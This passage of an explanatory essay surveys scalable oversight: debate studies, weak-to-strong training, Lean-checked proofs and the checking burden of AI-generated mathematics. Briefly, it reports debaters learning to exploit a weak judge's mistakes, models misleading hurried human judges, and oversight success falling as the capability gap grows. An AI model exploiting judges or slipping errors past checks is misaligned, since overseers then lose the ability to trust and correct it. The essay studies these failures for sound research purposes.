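A critic may be wrong, and a person who can't judge an answer may not be able to judge the critique either. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two models argue for opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, while a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

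That is a large gain, but the judges lacked only the text, and the debaters could quote it to them. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used model judges on a wider range of tasks, including maths and coding. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone. That second comparison gave mixed results on tasks where the judge could see everything.

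These findings suggest that debate is a good way to pass on missing facts, and a less reliable way to make up for missing skill. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested it without giving the debaters a hidden text. They recruited 507 people and asked them about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Roughly half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements over three turns, in at most 100 words a turn. The judges' accuracy before and after was:

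| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, right half the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant, but the gain on related subjects was not. Letting judges discuss the question with each other after the debate produced no further gain.

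The result favours debate, but 57.6% is a poor score when guessing would get 50%. Some of the rise may also be an artefact, because these judges began well below 50% and any who were guessing would tend to move back towards 50% on a second attempt. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, the final nine-point difference between debate and a single adviser could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues found that, across the debate and discussion groups combined, judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, and 75.0% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. A developer could train on only the high-confidence judgements, but this would discard nearly three quarters of the data.

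Carro and colleagues say the single adviser simulates the supervision people give in RLHF. The match isn't exact, because an RLHF annotator usually compares two answers. But neither answer points out what is wrong with the other, so the annotator still lacks the criticism that is supposed to make debate helpful.

Replacing the human judges with models gave inconsistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. In discussions among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that a panel needs members who make different mistakes.

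These experiments all used debate to help someone choose an answer, but debate can also supply rewards for training. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another 2026 study, by Kenton and colleagues, training through debate led to less of this exploitation than ordinary feedback from a model did. Neither result shows how well people would judge debates between models trained to persuade them.

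*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the debating models work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. The paper reports better results than debate when the judge is much weaker than the models. This seems sensible, since a judge who can't follow an argument about a whole proof may still be able to check one line of arithmetic.

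### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

Critiques and debate try to improve people's judgements. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens if the judgements stay poor. As a stand-in for people supervising a stronger model, they had a weak model label examples and trained a strong model on those labels. They measured the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

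$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model would score 90% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. A score of 60% would mean it had learned only to copy the weak model.

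On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model's labels. It could outperform its supervisor because it already knew much of what it needed from pretraining, so the labels mainly had to show which task to do. Burns and colleagues also encouraged the strong model to keep its own answer when it confidently disagreed with a label. This raised the share recovered to nearly 80% when the difference between the two models was largest.

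The result was much worse on the task closest to Meta's, where the models learned to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Simple training on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

As with the chess players' blunders, the effect of a supervisor's errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. A strong model can ignore errors that look random to it, but it can learn errors that follow a pattern. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people's errors more easily than a small model's, because pretraining text is full of human judgements. If so, their experiments would make poor supervision look safer than it is.

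### Checks that replace judgement

A developer can avoid some of these problems by replacing the judge with an automatic check, but tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for.

Checking the steps of an answer as well as its result gives a more detailed signal. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that this works best in maths, where the answer to a step can often be checked immediately. Open-ended work usually has no such answers, and the review concludes that it is too early to rank step-by-step checking against debate and other methods for systems in real use.

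A formal proof covers every case. In the programming language Lean, people or models can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to check that each step follows. Unlike a person's check, the kernel's isn't affected by fatigue or eloquent writing.

But the kernel checks only the statement it is given. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists, and a model supplies one with a formal proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy that statement. Someone has to notice that the statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

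A written proof can also differ from the formal one that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They start from a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$, and a faulty proof that factorises it as

$$(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

This factorisation is wrong, because at $x = 0$ the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and the result passed the check. The theorem was true and the formal proof was valid, but the written proof was wrong.

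In September 2026, OpenAI announced a major result, a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The company published a long paper and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the two. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean result needs five, so it assumes more to reach the same conclusion. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

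The paper may still be right, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is wrong. They say the Lean code establishes that the theorem is true, but that the paper still needs ordinary peer review. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues used ChatGPT to help document one of the mismatches. They told it that they suspected the lemma, and in just over three minutes it located the difference in both the paper and the code. People can verify this kind of critique. But the researchers had pointed ChatGPT to the right lemma, so the example doesn't show that it would have found the problem alone.

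### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most results came from a fixed procedure that used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In February, when OpenAI shared a model's attempts at only ten research-level problems, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

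About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. So people still had to check the statements of even the formalised results, though a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

The others needed much more work. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen more. Accounts differ on who found the mistakes. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) relays a Scientific American report that experts had detected the error.

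Mathematicians who read some of the manuscripts have given mixed reports. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his area and considered seven relevant. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. He expected mathematicians to take some time to accept the results.

Infobae collected other mathematicians' opinions in late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs without Lean versions will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the texts he read were better at citing other people's work. Another mathematician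 could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

These reactions come from a few people looking at small samples, so they don't give an error rate. The three withdrawals don't either, because nobody has checked most of the rest to the same standard. It would also help to see the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish.

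Some of the results are already useful to people who can't fully assess them. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The proof simplified his own research, but other mathematicians hadn't yet checked it, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it. If the proof is wrong, work that relies on it may fail too, as happened with the withdrawn manuscripts.

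### Seventeen million lines and five statements

A proof outside OpenAI's collection shows how well formal checking can work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines.

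Rubinstein could check the proof without reading all the files, which nobody could have done in a day. The files prove five theorems, and he explained why the theorems' formal statements match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. He scanned the code for hidden assumptions and had two independently written kernels check the proof. Both accepted it the day after the announcement.

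The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof of the original hypothesis on the same day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several checkers on a copy of the proof isolated from any malicious code in the original files. Rubinstein used Claude Code, another Anthropic product, to run his checks, but published his scripts so that others could repeat the checks.

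This is the best example so far of people reliably supervising work far beyond what they could have written. It was possible because mathematicians had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and many people understood exactly what it meant. A new result in an obscure field might need new definitions, and someone would have to check each one.

It also left mathematicians without an explanation. Rubinstein's draft of a readable account runs to 265 pages and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. People can be sure that the theorem is true without being able to say whether the proof is good, meaning that it is clear or opens up other problems. A kernel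 can't judge those qualities, so developers would need another source of judgements to train a model to write illuminating proofs.

### Can human judgement keep pace?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, in areas from sport to academic research. For example, a reviewer spends a few hours on a paper that took months to write, though reviewers may disagree with each other. If evaluation remains easier, people can supervise models that are somewhat better than they are, and use those models to help supervise the next ones.

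The experiments give this view some support. Critiques helped people find flaws they had missed, and debate helped them correct false beliefs. The Riemann hypothesis example shows that, with the right tools, people can have little to check even when the work is enormous.

However, the 722 manuscripts reverse Leike's example of academic research. The model spent about three hours of computation on an average result, and an expert may need much longer to check one. About 216 of the 372 main results had no Lean proof. If each of these took an expert two weeks to check, checking them all would take one person more than eight years. A mathematician may still find it easier to check a proof than to come up with it, but the relevant comparison is now between a mathematician's checking and a model's writing.

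For some tasks, judging is harder than writing, even for people. A programmer can easily write a program that she knows will stop, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. She knows how her own program works, whereas someone who receives it has to work that out. Hiding a flaw in a large program is also easier than proving that it has none. Safety often depends on this kind of judgement, because the supervisor has to know that a piece of work contains no serious fault, not just that it looks better than another.

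In related work, Bastounis and colleagues prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into formal language is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will stop. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all possible texts. People can still check a particular translation, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, so the result is weaker evidence against human supervision than it may sound.

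Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four games to measure how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one as the gap in ability grows. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger side would normally win about ten times for every loss, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% in the other three games. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes, success rates fell for every method as the stronger model improved. Models played both roles, so people might do better or worse, but the trend is a reason to doubt that any one method will keep working indefinitely.

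Much of the disagreement comes down to whether difficult work can be broken into pieces that a person can check, and how reliably she checks them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two ways this can go wrong: a check may let a false claim through even when she does it properly, or she may do it incorrectly. Suppose the first happens 20% of the time and the second 10%, and that a botched check always lets the claim through. A false claim then survives one check with probability

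$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

A false claim passes three independent checks only about 2% of the time. But if the checks miss the same kinds of errors, a false claim that passes the first will probably pass the others too.

Optimists can point out that using different models as critics, or having different people vote, makes the checks more independent. Those who expect the gap to close can reply that training reinforces whatever gets past the checks, so the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that every checker misses. The studies of models misleading human judges show that this can happen with a single, hurried judge. No study described here has trained a strong model for long against people aided by good critics, a debate opponent and formal checks, so nobody knows how much longer that combination would keep working.

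Many of the most important tasks also have no equivalent of the five theorem statements. There is no formal definition of sound medical advice or of a fair exception to a company's rules. Even in mathematics, people sometimes must use slower methods. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe fundamental forces, rests on firm mathematical foundations. According to Hindustan Times, the company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, and the physicists have said they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.
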